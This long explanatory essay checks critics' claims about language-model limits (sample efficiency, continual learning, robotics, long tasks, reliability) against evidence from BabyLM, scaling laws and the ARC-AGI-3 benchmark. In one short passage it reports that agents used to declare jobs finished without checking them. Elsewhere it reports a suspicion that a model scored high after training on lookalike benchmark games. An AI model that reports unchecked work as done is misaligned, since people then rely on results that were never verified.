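# Critics' Claims About Language Models That Still Held in 2026

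## What the critics claimed and how to judge a claim

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are each built on one, though their makers have since added other kinds of training and a lot of ordinary software. Critics have been predicting the limits of these systems for years. Their doubts about mathematics and formal reasoning have largely proved wrong. Five other claims have held up better: language models need far more data than a person does to learn the same thing, they learn nothing lasting after release, they control robot hands poorly, they lose track during long tasks, and nobody can count on them to get something right every time.

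Two critics, Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, come up often. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on neural networks. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, when he left to found AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models. Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks are not enough by themselves. Both have a stake in being right, LeCun financially and Marcus in his reputation, so the exact wording of their claims matters, as does who judged whether those claims held.

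### From predicting words to acting as an agent

The network contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run a very large body of text through the network. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the word that actually appears there gets a slightly higher probability next time. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, LeCun gives the example of a sentence about a cat chasing something in the kitchen, with the word for what it chases left blank. Only a few words fit, and the network can represent this uncertainty as a list of probabilities, one for each word in its vocabulary.

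In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, a person or program rates them, and training shifts the weights towards the answers that rated well. People often do the rating, but LeCun and Manyika (2026) point out in *Learning Abstractions* that software can run a computer program or check a mathematical proof without human help. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems and earns a reward when an automatic check accepts the result. A verifier is any procedure, automatic or human, that decides whether an answer or a piece of work is correct. Unlike most other work, mathematics and programming have verifiers that take little time and effort to use.

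After a company releases a model, the weights normally stay fixed. The contents of the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, can still change. Adding a few worked examples to the window often improves the answers. This is in-context learning, and it doesn't change the weights, so the next conversation starts from the same place as the last. Continual learning, by contrast, would mean improving through a sequence of experiences while keeping what was learned before. Developers cannot achieve it simply by continuing to train the model, partly because of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new.

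An agent is a language model that uses tools step by step, receiving the result of each step before continuing. The software around it, called the harness, provides its tools, manages its context and stores its notes. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) compares the model to an expert locked in a room who can only pass slips of paper under the door. The harness is outside the room, where it carries out the request on each slip and controls what goes back in. The harness can be a large program. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code, its programming agent. The code ran to more than 500,000 lines, and researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model requests an action, the program carries it out, and the cycle repeats.

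In an interview of November 2026, Marcus accused AI companies of telling the public that they only enlarge language models, while they also surround the models with traditional programming. That is roughly the hybrid, or "neurosymbolic", design he recommended in 2022, so he arguably deserves some credit. The design also makes his older claims harder to test, because any success by a model combined with such programming can count as support for his view. LeCun similarly distinguishes a "pure" language model from one that generates many candidate answers for a second network to choose from. But people use the versions with tools and extra training, so the useful sense of "language model" includes them, and claims about the bare network should be labeled as such.

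### The five claims

Sample efficiency is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of data or number of attempts. LeCun's standard example is driving. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022 that most teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, whereas a self-driving car still could not drive properly after millions of simulated hours. In the podcast's March 2024 episode, *Yann Lecun*, he added the examples of clearing the dinner table and filling the dishwasher, which any ten-year-old can learn. LeCun agrees that teenagers start with years of background knowledge, but asks how babies acquire it, since they can do little except watch. He has since compared a model's training text with what a small child has seen, as Gamble reports in *AI for the Real World*.

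Some people in the AI industry agree with the critics that language models lack lasting learning. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, named learning from a few examples, continual learning and long-term memory among the missing pieces at Davos in January 2026, but still put human-level AI five to ten years away. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, have also pointed to the lack of learning on the job.

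The main hope for robots is the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. LeCun said in January 2025 that no robot could do what a cat can do, and a year later that there were still no domestic robots. Marcus predicted that nobody would release in 2025 a humanoid remotely as capable as Rosie, the robot maid in the cartoon *The Jetsons*. He said humanoids' motor control might be impressive, but expected their situational awareness and flexibility to stay poor. For 2026 he expected home robots to be "all demo and very little product".

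The claims about long tasks and about reliability overlap, but it helps to separate them. The time horizon measures length as the time a skilled human would need for a task that the model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate. LeCun doubts agents because, he argues, they cannot foresee the results of their actions and so cannot plan. He repeated this in an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, which the university's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) describes. Reliability means succeeding consistently, even when conditions change slightly, with failures that are predictable and limited in harm. An agent with an eight-hour horizon at a 50% success rate is still too unreliable to run a payroll. Marcus predicted that unreliability would persist through 2025, as would hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact. Ilya Sutskever,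 then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Patel in 2023 that he did not expect language models to disappoint economically, but that if they did, his guess at the reason would be reliability.

### Three strengths of claim

A critic who says "language models can't do this" may be making one of three claims. The weakest is that the best models fail at the task today. A stronger claim is that they will still fail at it on a specific future date. The strongest is that no language model can ever do it, whatever its size, training or tools.

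LeCun went through all three in about a minute at a January 2025 panel, transcribed in the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*. He first forecast that a new kind of architecture would emerge within three to five years. Then he listed four things that current systems "really don't do very well": understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and complex planning. He followed this with the much stronger claim that "LLMs are not capable of any of this."

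His evidence was that AI could pass the bar exam while no robot matched a cat. This is good evidence for the weakest reading, since nobody had such a robot to show, but it does little to support the strongest. There would be no cat-like robots if language models were a dead end for robotics, but also if robot training data were merely scarce or robot hands were badly built. Choosing between these explanations requires the further premise that no amount of extra data or training could supply what is missing.

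LeCun does have an argument of that kind. A network can assign a probability to every possible next word, but nobody knows how to write down a useful probability distribution over all possible next frames of a video, so the method that works for text does not carry over to the physical world. That argument has to be judged on its own merits, and the lack of an AI as intelligent as a cat adds little support for it.

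Reasoning, one of the four items on LeCun's own list, shows the danger, because models have since made large advances in mathematics. Gamble reports that LeCun now accepts language models for two fields, coding and mathematics. LeCun could answer that the successful systems are no longer pure language models, because they search through candidates and check them. That would be fair, but his claim in principle would then cover only a kind of system that the leading companies no longer sell by itself.

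Marcus had been in a similar dispute earlier. He had put simple questions to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and taken its failures as a sign that training on text was not enough. *My Bet*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, put the same questions to a later version of GPT-3, along with a similar question for each in case OpenAI had patched the famous ones by hand. Many of the failures had disappeared. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, Marcus conceded that many individual mistakes had been fixed, but showed that the newer models still made mistakes on easy word problems. He blamed the same cause as before, the lack of an internal model of how events unfold.

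Critics and enthusiasts both had a point. A kind of error that persists across several generations of models is better evidence of a deep cause than any single wrong answer. But someone has to define that kind of error before the next model is released. Otherwise a patient critic will always find another wrong answer, and an enthusiast will always find another that has been fixed.

### Four questions and three verdicts

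Most disputes over these claims come from undefined terms. Specifying four things prevents much of the confusion: the quantity being measured, such as a success rate, a number of examples or hours of work; the humans used for comparison, including whether they are novices or professionals and how much practice they have had; the help the system gets from its harness, tools or a person; and the date.

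The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) contains a forecast that nearly meets the standard for a claim that can be judged. It predicts that after a month of working for customers, some agent will fail half as often on new tasks, with the same underlying model as before. The forecast gives a quantity, limits the help the agent can get by ruling out model upgrades, and will be graded by the report in 2027. It lacks only a human comparison, such as how far a new employee's error rate falls in the same month. By contrast, one embarrassing failure a year would satisfy Marcus's forecast that a lack of reliability "will continue to haunt generative AI".

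The four answers lead to one of three verdicts. A claim *holds* if the best systems at the given date, with the agreed help, still fall clearly short of the human comparison. It *holds in a weaker form* if a gap remains only for a narrower version of the claim, such as one limited to fewer kinds of task or to systems without a harness. It is *overtaken* if systems now match the comparison. These verdicts don't establish whether a limit is permanent.

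Marcus's prediction about agents is a good test case. He wrote that they would be hyped throughout 2025 "but far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". He didn't specify a measure of reliability, but a natural one is the share of ordinary office tasks that an agent finishes correctly without correction. The standard for comparison is a competent employee, the agent can use whatever harness came with the product, and the date for judging the prediction is the end of 2025.

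Newport found in *Why Didn't AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that agents had fallen well short of what their promoters had announced. In one case, ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's general-purpose agent, spent fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Infobae's columnist, who builds such systems for companies, recalls that until 2025 a model left to work alone for ten steps would lose track of its task. It would report jobs as finished without checking them, and on long jobs it would forget the middle. These are anecdotes, and neither writer gives a failure rate, but both describe large shortfalls.

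Programming is a difficult case for the prediction. Newport complained that no other line of work got an equivalent of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which implies that programmers did get something worth having. Software development is hardly a "very narrow" use. Still, a programmer who reviews an agent's changes before accepting them can benefit from an agent that is often wrong, so wide use does not establish reliability. The prediction therefore *holds* for 2025, though programming would have required the weaker verdict if Marcus had written "useful" instead of "reliable". The prediction covered only 2025, so an assessment of agents in late 2026 needs its own evidence.

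### How Marcus's lists scored

Marcus sorted his 25 predictions for 2025 by confidence and put 17 in the top group. At the end of the year he counted 16 of the 17 as correct but did not say which one had failed.

He didn't cheat, but the number is less impressive than it sounds. Several of the seventeen predictions have little to do with what a language model can do: copyright lawsuits would continue, power consumption would rise, and the United States would regulate little. Others were almost certain to succeed or fail together. If generative AI stays unreliable, hallucinations, reasoning errors and unreliable agents will probably persist too, so one correct judgement counts as four correct predictions.

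The most precisely stated claim was a forecast with a threshold and a deadline: no single system would solve more than four of ten challenges by the end of 2025. Marcus had drawn up the challenges for a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Ordinary people could solve some of them, but only exceptional people could solve the others. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) put the number solved by September 2026 at "approximately zero", though he is a party to the bet he is scoring.

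Marcus asked Oliver Habryka, who heads the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, to check his seven core predictions for 2024. Marcus had judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3, the reasoning model that OpenAI announced that December. (He also admitted that he had been flatly wrong about investors' appetite for OpenAI.) Habryka turned each prediction into its opposite and asked which version described 2024 better. He scored the predictions 3.25 out of 7, and thought that 4, or at a stretch 5, would be defensible.

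Habryka gave Marcus full marks for predicting price wars and no robust solution to hallucinations, and most of a mark for predicting that no company would have much protection from competitors. Marcus had expected seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4, and Habryka counted more than twenty. Habryka scored "modest lasting corporate adoption" as plainly false and gave almost no credit for the prediction of modest profits.

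The sharpest dispute was over the prediction of "no massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". Habryka judged that it had failed because he considered the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 a massive advance. Marcus called the whole exercise uncharitable. He had named GPT-5 as a yardstick when, he said, practically everybody thought it was imminent, and it had not appeared. He also objected that companies trying out a product is not the same as adopting it. The wording on GPT-5 is flawed because it fits both men's readings, and a prediction tied to a product name can change from true to false when a company renames a product. A threshold on an agreed test, written down in advance, would have left them much less to argue about.

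## Checking sample efficiency in language: a model's text and a child's

The claim about sample efficiency seems easiest to check in language, because a child and a language model both learn it and we can count the words each receives. The gap between them depends on the unit, though. LeCun counts in bytes as well as words, and he finds no gap in bytes.

### Counting words

Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many companies keep their totals secret, but the makers of several recent open models have reported training on between 15 trillion and 40 trillion tokens. If we take 30 trillion as typical, that is about 22.5 trillion English words, at about three-quarters of a word per token.

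Researchers estimate how many words a child hears by sampling a few hours and extrapolating, since nobody records everything. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, puts a soft upper bound at about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. Children in homes with little talk may hear a tenth of that. A 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week might have taken in 400 million words from speech and print. A parent's estimate in *AI Learning Efficiency* is higher, at 105 million words by the age of four, but it assumes 100 words a minute for twelve hours every day, a rate the writer calls ludicrous.

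| Person | Words heard or read | Model's 22.5 trillion words as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, little talk at home | 6 million | 3,750,000 |
| Five-year-old, upper bound | 60 million | 375,000 |
| 20-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 56,000 |

Frank described a gap of four or five orders of magnitude between the amount of language models are trained on and the amount children hear. His figures for models came from GPT-3 (2020) and Chinchilla (2022), whose training sets he put at half a trillion and one trillion tokens. Training sets have since grown about thirtyfold, while children hear no more than before, so the gap has widened.

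### Counting bytes

LeCun's calculation starts with a four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves together have about 2 million fibres, and he assumes that each carries about one byte per second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 1 byte ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

The model's 30 trillion tokens, at roughly three bytes each, come to 0.9 × 10^14 bytes. By this count, the child and the model have received about the same amount of data. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that LeCun made this comparison at the 2026 RAISE Summit in Paris and said a person would need about 400,000 years to read all that text.

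An earlier version of LeCun's comparison gave the child about 50 times as much data as the biggest model. It assumed ten bytes per fibre per second and only 10 trillion tokens of text, as *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reports. The later version's lower rate is better, since recordings from guinea-pig retinas suggest a little over one byte per fibre per second. Even so, the tie it gives between child and model is accurate only to within a factor of ten or so, because the two eyes see nearly the same scene, one moment looks much like the next, and text is repetitive too.

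LeCun concludes that text carries too little information for a system to learn how the world works. Video is more repetitive, but he considers that an advantage, because a system that learns by prediction needs regularities to find. He is therefore working on a different architecture that learns from video, which he describes in LeCun and Manyika.

The calculation weakens the claim that children need less data, because a four-year-old has received about as much as the largest models if vision is counted. If a teenager learns to drive in 20 hours because of all those years of watching, as LeCun can still argue, then the short practice time isn't evidence that the brain learns more from each byte. The comparison also leaves out the images and video that many current models train on.

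Children blind from birth provide a natural test of whether a child's visual data makes up for the trillions of extra words a model is trained on. They learn to speak fluently, although their first words often come late. In the 1980s the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl who raised her hands when someone told her to look up. She had worked out a meaning of "look" that suited exploring by touch.

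A blind child lacks most of the data in LeCun's calculation. Each auditory nerve has about 30,000 fibres, so at one byte per second per fibre, the two ears deliver about 3.5 trillion bytes in 16,000 hours, or 3% of the visual total. Blind children's success in learning language shows that it doesn't require the 10^14 bytes that put the child level with the model. It doesn't show that a stream of words would be enough, because blind children also touch things, move around and talk with people who respond to them. Words are therefore the fairer unit for language, though bytes may still be better for LeCun's main interest, understanding the physical world.

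### What more text buys

Developers use so much text because each further improvement takes a multiple of what came before. In 2022 the DeepMind team behind Chinchilla trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted the results with a formula, known as a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the third is the loss added by having too little text.

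To halve the third term, D^β has to double, so D has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/β). The DeepMind team estimated β at 0.28, which makes the factor 2^3.57, or about 12. Halving the term twice therefore takes about 140 times the original text. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI refitted the same results in 2024 and got a β of about 0.37. That lowers the factor for one halving to about 6.5, which is a big correction, but returns still diminish in the same pattern.

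The formula also gives a rough idea of how a model would do with a child's 60 million words, or about 80 million tokens. With the 2022 constants, the data term is about 2.5 for 80 million tokens and 0.07 for 30 trillion. The floor, E, is 1.69, so the shortage of text would more than double the loss. A larger model couldn't make up for it, because N doesn't appear in the data term. This counts against one popular explanation of children's efficiency, that the brain is just an enormous network with more than 100 trillion connections. The evidence is weak because the DeepMind runs used billions of tokens, a range far above 80 million. The constants also describe one way of training, and a better method could change them.

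### Getting more from the same text

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) studied how much a better training method could reduce the text a model needs, assuming a future in which computing power is plentiful and new text is scarce. The study limited itself to 200 million tokens of web text, or about 150 million words, which is roughly comparable to what a child hears while growing up.

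The usual approach of repeating the text and enlarging the model soon stopped working. The models overfitted, becoming too closely tuned to the training text and worse at predicting any other text. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

The researchers increased weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small during training, to as much as 30 times the standard setting. Larger models then did steadily better, with the loss approaching an estimated floor of 3.43. The researchers also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which lowered the floor to 3.27 after they tuned the settings. They estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well as both changes combined.

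That figure compares projected limits for unlimited computing power, so nobody has trained a model that reaches it. But when the researchers trained a single small model to imitate a group of eight, it kept 83% of the benefit of averaging. In a separate experiment on mathematical text, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than ordinary training did with 73 billion, which they put at a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Those models had already been through general pretraining, so the 17.5-fold figure doesn't apply to learning a language from scratch.

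A fivefold saving would be very valuable to a company running out of text, but it is small next to a ratio of 375,000. Closing that gap would take about eight fivefold savings multiplied together.

### Training on a child's budget

A more direct test is to give a model a human amount of language and see what it learns. Academic researchers have run such a competition, BabyLM, every year since 2023. Its Strict track allows 100 million words of training text, and its Strict-Small track allows 10 million. At first, entrants could repeat the text as often as they liked, but the organizers came to regard hundreds of repetitions as unrealistic for a child (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). Since 2025 they have capped total exposure at 1 billion words for Strict and 100 million for Strict-Small, which usually means ten passes through the text.

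The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The keys to the cabinet are missing" and "The keys to the cabinet is missing". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing scores 50%.

Most winners have changed the model's training task. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in blanked-out words using the context on both sides. The 2025 Strict-Small winner on language tasks adjusted its blanks as training went on, focusing on the words the model predicted least well. The Strict winner that year was a diffusion model, which learns to restore text from versions with many words missing.

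Imitating childhood more literally has worked less well. Entrants keep trying to train models on simple sentences first, with little consistent benefit. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compares speech addressed to children with Wikipedia in English, French and German, and shows that the speech isn't reliably better training material.

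Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some entries did about as well on the grammar benchmark BLiMP as a 70-billion-weight version of Llama, Meta's open model. On GLUE, a set of tasks that includes judging whether one sentence follows from another, the entries remained below both Llama and people. The 2025 round also brought little progress in the Strict track. The track's winner averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, compared with 63.0 for the best version of GPT-BERT, a baseline the organizers had retrained under the new limit.

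In-context learning is a more serious gap. The organizers had hoped to test the models by prompting them, without extra training for each task, but found that 100 million words were too few for robust in-context learning to emerge. Charpentier and colleagues point to earlier research in which models developed the internal circuits needed for it only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is roughly 30 to 60 times the upper estimate for a five-year-old. Frank notes that even children who hear much less can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

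If children rely heavily on vision to learn language, adding pictures should help these small models, but so far it hasn't. The 2025 track for models trained on text and images received one entry, which scored below both baselines. However, captioned photographs are a poor substitute for what a child sees in a day, and the track's rules gave entrants little freedom in how to process the images.

The results of the 2026 round are still provisional because its workshop is in late October. The round has a new track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) describe an entry that was in first place when they submitted it, 11 points above their baseline. Part of the improvement came from having a large language model summarize and translate the training text. The entry kept to the word limit, but the large model had learned from far more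 text than any child hears, so the result is useful engineering but poor evidence about what a learner can do with a child's data.

*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports a best score of 80.75% on BLiMP, a test of English grammar, on the 2026 leaderboard in early May. That score was in the Strict category. In tests by BLiMP's designers, people agreed with the intended answers about 89% of the time.

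In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon doubt that we can learn much about children from the competition. They point out that a child hears each sentence once, whereas a model may go through its text ten times. The 2025 Strict-Small winner used no speech addressed to children. They also find that models trained on realistic data still generally score below people on tests of syntax. Wilcox and other BabyLM organizers (2025) accept that the methods aren't yet a plausible account of how children learn, but maintain that models can learn robust generalizations about language from a human-sized amount of text. Both positions seem right, because the results are good evidence that a learner can get a lot of grammar from 100 million words but poor evidence that children do it in the same way.

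### Evolution's head start and the model's extra knowledge

A child's brain isn't blank at birth. Some researchers think infants are born with knowledge of objects, agents and events, and others think the brain's structure lets such knowledge develop quickly. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children must be born with limits on the grammars they will consider, because what they hear is compatible with infinitely many. If evolution gave children some of what they need to learn language, then counting only the words they hear after birth makes the comparison unfair to the model.

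However, the size of the human genome limits how much evolution can have passed on. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, or 750 million bytes for the entire body. The model's training text is more than 100,000 times as large. The genome also cannot contain the vocabulary of English, since a baby learns whichever language the people around it use. It could contain good starting assumptions and learning rules, which might greatly reduce the data a child needs.

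Researchers have begun to train models on artificial data before language so that they learn more efficiently from text. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) describes a BabyLM entry that trained first on artificial structured data. In another 2026 experiment, Lee and colleagues first trained a model to infer the hidden rules behind patterns from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. The approach works, but the gains so far are modest.

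The evolutionary objection is a good reason not to infer from the word counts that the brain has a better learning algorithm, but it doesn't change how much text a model needs. Developers today have no access to whatever evolution gave the child, so they have to make up for it with data or better design.

Another objection is that the model learns far more than the child, since its text covers law, chemistry, computer code and dozens of languages. Developers also use more text than they need. Kim and colleagues note that training uses computing power most efficiently at about 20 tokens per weight, but companies may train small models on 2,000 per weight because small models are cheaper to run. The 375,000 ratio therefore overstates how much text it takes to learn what a child knows. For grammar, BabyLM suggests that the true ratio is quite small. Its 100 million words are less than twice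 the upper estimate for a five-year-old, although the model goes through them several times.

The breadth of the model's knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole gap in sample efficiency. Matching the model's 22.5 trillion words would take about 56,000 well-read 20-year-olds with no overlap in what they had heard or read, and real people's experience overlaps a great deal. The small models' trouble with in-context learning also has nothing to do with obscure facts, since a child can follow the rules of a new game without knowing any chemistry.

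### The verdict for language

A fair comparison should count words of language, use a school-age child as the human, and allow the model up to ten passes through text that no larger model has prepared. On those terms, the claim holds as of October 2026. Models trained on 100 million words come close to people on grammar, but they remain clearly behind in comprehension and in learning from a few examples. The broader claim that a child needs less data of every kind doesn't follow, because a sighted four-year-old has taken in about as many bytes as the largest models.

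The gap's size is much less certain than its existence. The 375,000 figure reflects how much text developers use, and much of that text teaches models things no child knows. For in-context learning, the 2.5 to 5 billion tokens suggest a gap of at least 30 to 60 times with standard training methods. An entry that learned reliably from examples in its context window after training on 100 million words, without a larger model's help, would be strong evidence against the claim.

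## Checking how quickly a system learns an unfamiliar task

Developers pretrain a model once, but users give it new tasks every day. For users, the useful measure is how many attempts the model needs to learn each task. Critics often confuse this with how much data the model needed for pretraining, but a model can use training data inefficiently and still learn a new task in a few attempts. The small BabyLM models' trouble with in-context learning suggests that heavy training may even make quick learning possible.

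### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released a test of the second quantity in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the test, which consists of 135 puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, gets no instructions and isn't told the aim of the game. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell, and the game doesn't advance until the player acts. The player has to find out what each action does, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win.

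The designers left words, numbers and cultural conventions, such as green for "go", out of the games. Players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. Twenty-five of the games are public. They have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026). The foundation tests companies' models on 55 "semi-private" games and keeps another 55 for its competition. These 110 games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones.

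Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. This is what it means by saying that humans can solve 100% of the games, so a typical person wouldn't finish them all. For each level, the foundation ranked the people who completed it by their number of actions and took the upper median, for example the third of five. That number is the human baseline, h. A system that completes the level in a actions scores:

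S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text gives 115% as the maximum. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, applies the cap after squaring, as above.

Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels:

E = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

Unfinished levels score zero. E also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the system completed, so high efficiency on early levels can't make up for not finishing later ones. The final score is the average over all games.

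Here is an invented example with five levels:

| Level and weight | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 7.06, and dividing by 15 gives 47%. The system lost three-quarters of the credit for level 2 because it took twice as many actions as the baseline. Failing level 5 reduced its score for the whole game by a third of the available credit.

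Only actions in the game count toward the score, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without penalty. The score therefore measures how much experience a system needs, not how much computing power it uses. To limit costs, the foundation stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions as a human on a level.

### From 0.50% to 99.9%

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 at its release was 0.37%, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The human baseline was then the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The ARC Prize Foundation switched to the easier upper median in its April revision, which put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. If the semi-private games have about seven levels each, as the public ones do, a model could score 0.50% by completing the tutorial level at human speed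 in eight of the 55 games and doing nothing else. Two later models scored lower, GPT-5.5 with 0.43% and Opus 4.7 with 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

Scores then rose quickly. All the results below are for the semi-private games.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March, rescored in April | Standard | 0.50% |
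| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The two harnesses differ in what the model keeps between moves. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes in its visible replies. It loses any private reasoning behind a move, so it may have to work out the same rule again. The Provider Adapter harness preserves that private reasoning and uses compaction, which condenses a long history to fit in the context window.

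OpenAI had drawn attention to the problem in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol was far behind Opus 5. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol completed all six levels with its reasoning retained and compaction switched on. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol scored 38.3% overall with these settings, against 7.8% in the official test. That is nearly a fivefold rise, but OpenAI reported a tripling, so the 38.3% and 7.8% probably come from different sets of games. Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they weren't developed for the benchmark and any customer could use them.

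The same caution applies to Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. Astra's comparable score is 62.7%, still eight times Sol's.

The Provider Adapter result is more relevant for a comparison with people, though, because human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago and would probably do much worse with only their notes. Memory seems to matter more here than the amount of reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none". Strangely, with the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% at "none" and only 17.5% at "low". This may be because at "none" the model does more of its thinking in the visible reply,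 which the harness keeps.

In a Provider Adapter run, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, so a low score mostly means that the model never worked out the game. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could solve the games. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while human testers received about $13 per game they tried, before bonuses.

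The latest results come from the foundation's annual competition. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, a press release from one entrant, reports that the foundation announced the winners on 4 December 2026. The entrant came second of 4,923 teams on ARC-AGI-3, 1.40 percentage points behind the winner and 11.86 ahead of a team from Nvidia. The release doesn't give the scores themselves. Teams can design their systems for these games, so a high score is weaker evidence about how a general-purpose model handles an unfamiliar task.

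### Quick learning or earlier practice

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's competition, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. This is valid only if the person and the model start with the same relevant knowledge. A player who has seen a hundred similar games needs fewer actions even if they learn no faster, and Astra's developers may have given it a lot of such practice.

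Some evidence suggests that Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, was trained on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his tests can't show what training data Anthropic used. The pattern would also fit Ilya Sutskever's view that models generalize much worse than people.

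The foundation had warned about this kind of practice, in which a developer could generate large numbers of lookalike games, train a model on them and get a high score without improving the model at anything else. It believes something similar had already happened, intentionally or not, with its two earlier benchmarks, which used static grid puzzles. While solving one of those puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. Keeping the test games secret prevents a model from memorizing the answers, but a developer can still train it on similar games.

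Practice can't be the whole explanation, however, because the semi-private games share few mechanics with the public ones. Even a well-prepared model has to discover how each game works, and Astra's notes seem to record this process. In one game, it invented a shorthand for the lengths of coloured mechanisms and the order to change them in. In a separate test that let it write programs, it started a maze game by writing code to find a route, then added rules for combat and later a model of how the patrols moved. ARC Prize concludes that Astra turns unfamiliar games into compact sets of rules, and considers this real progress towards generalization.

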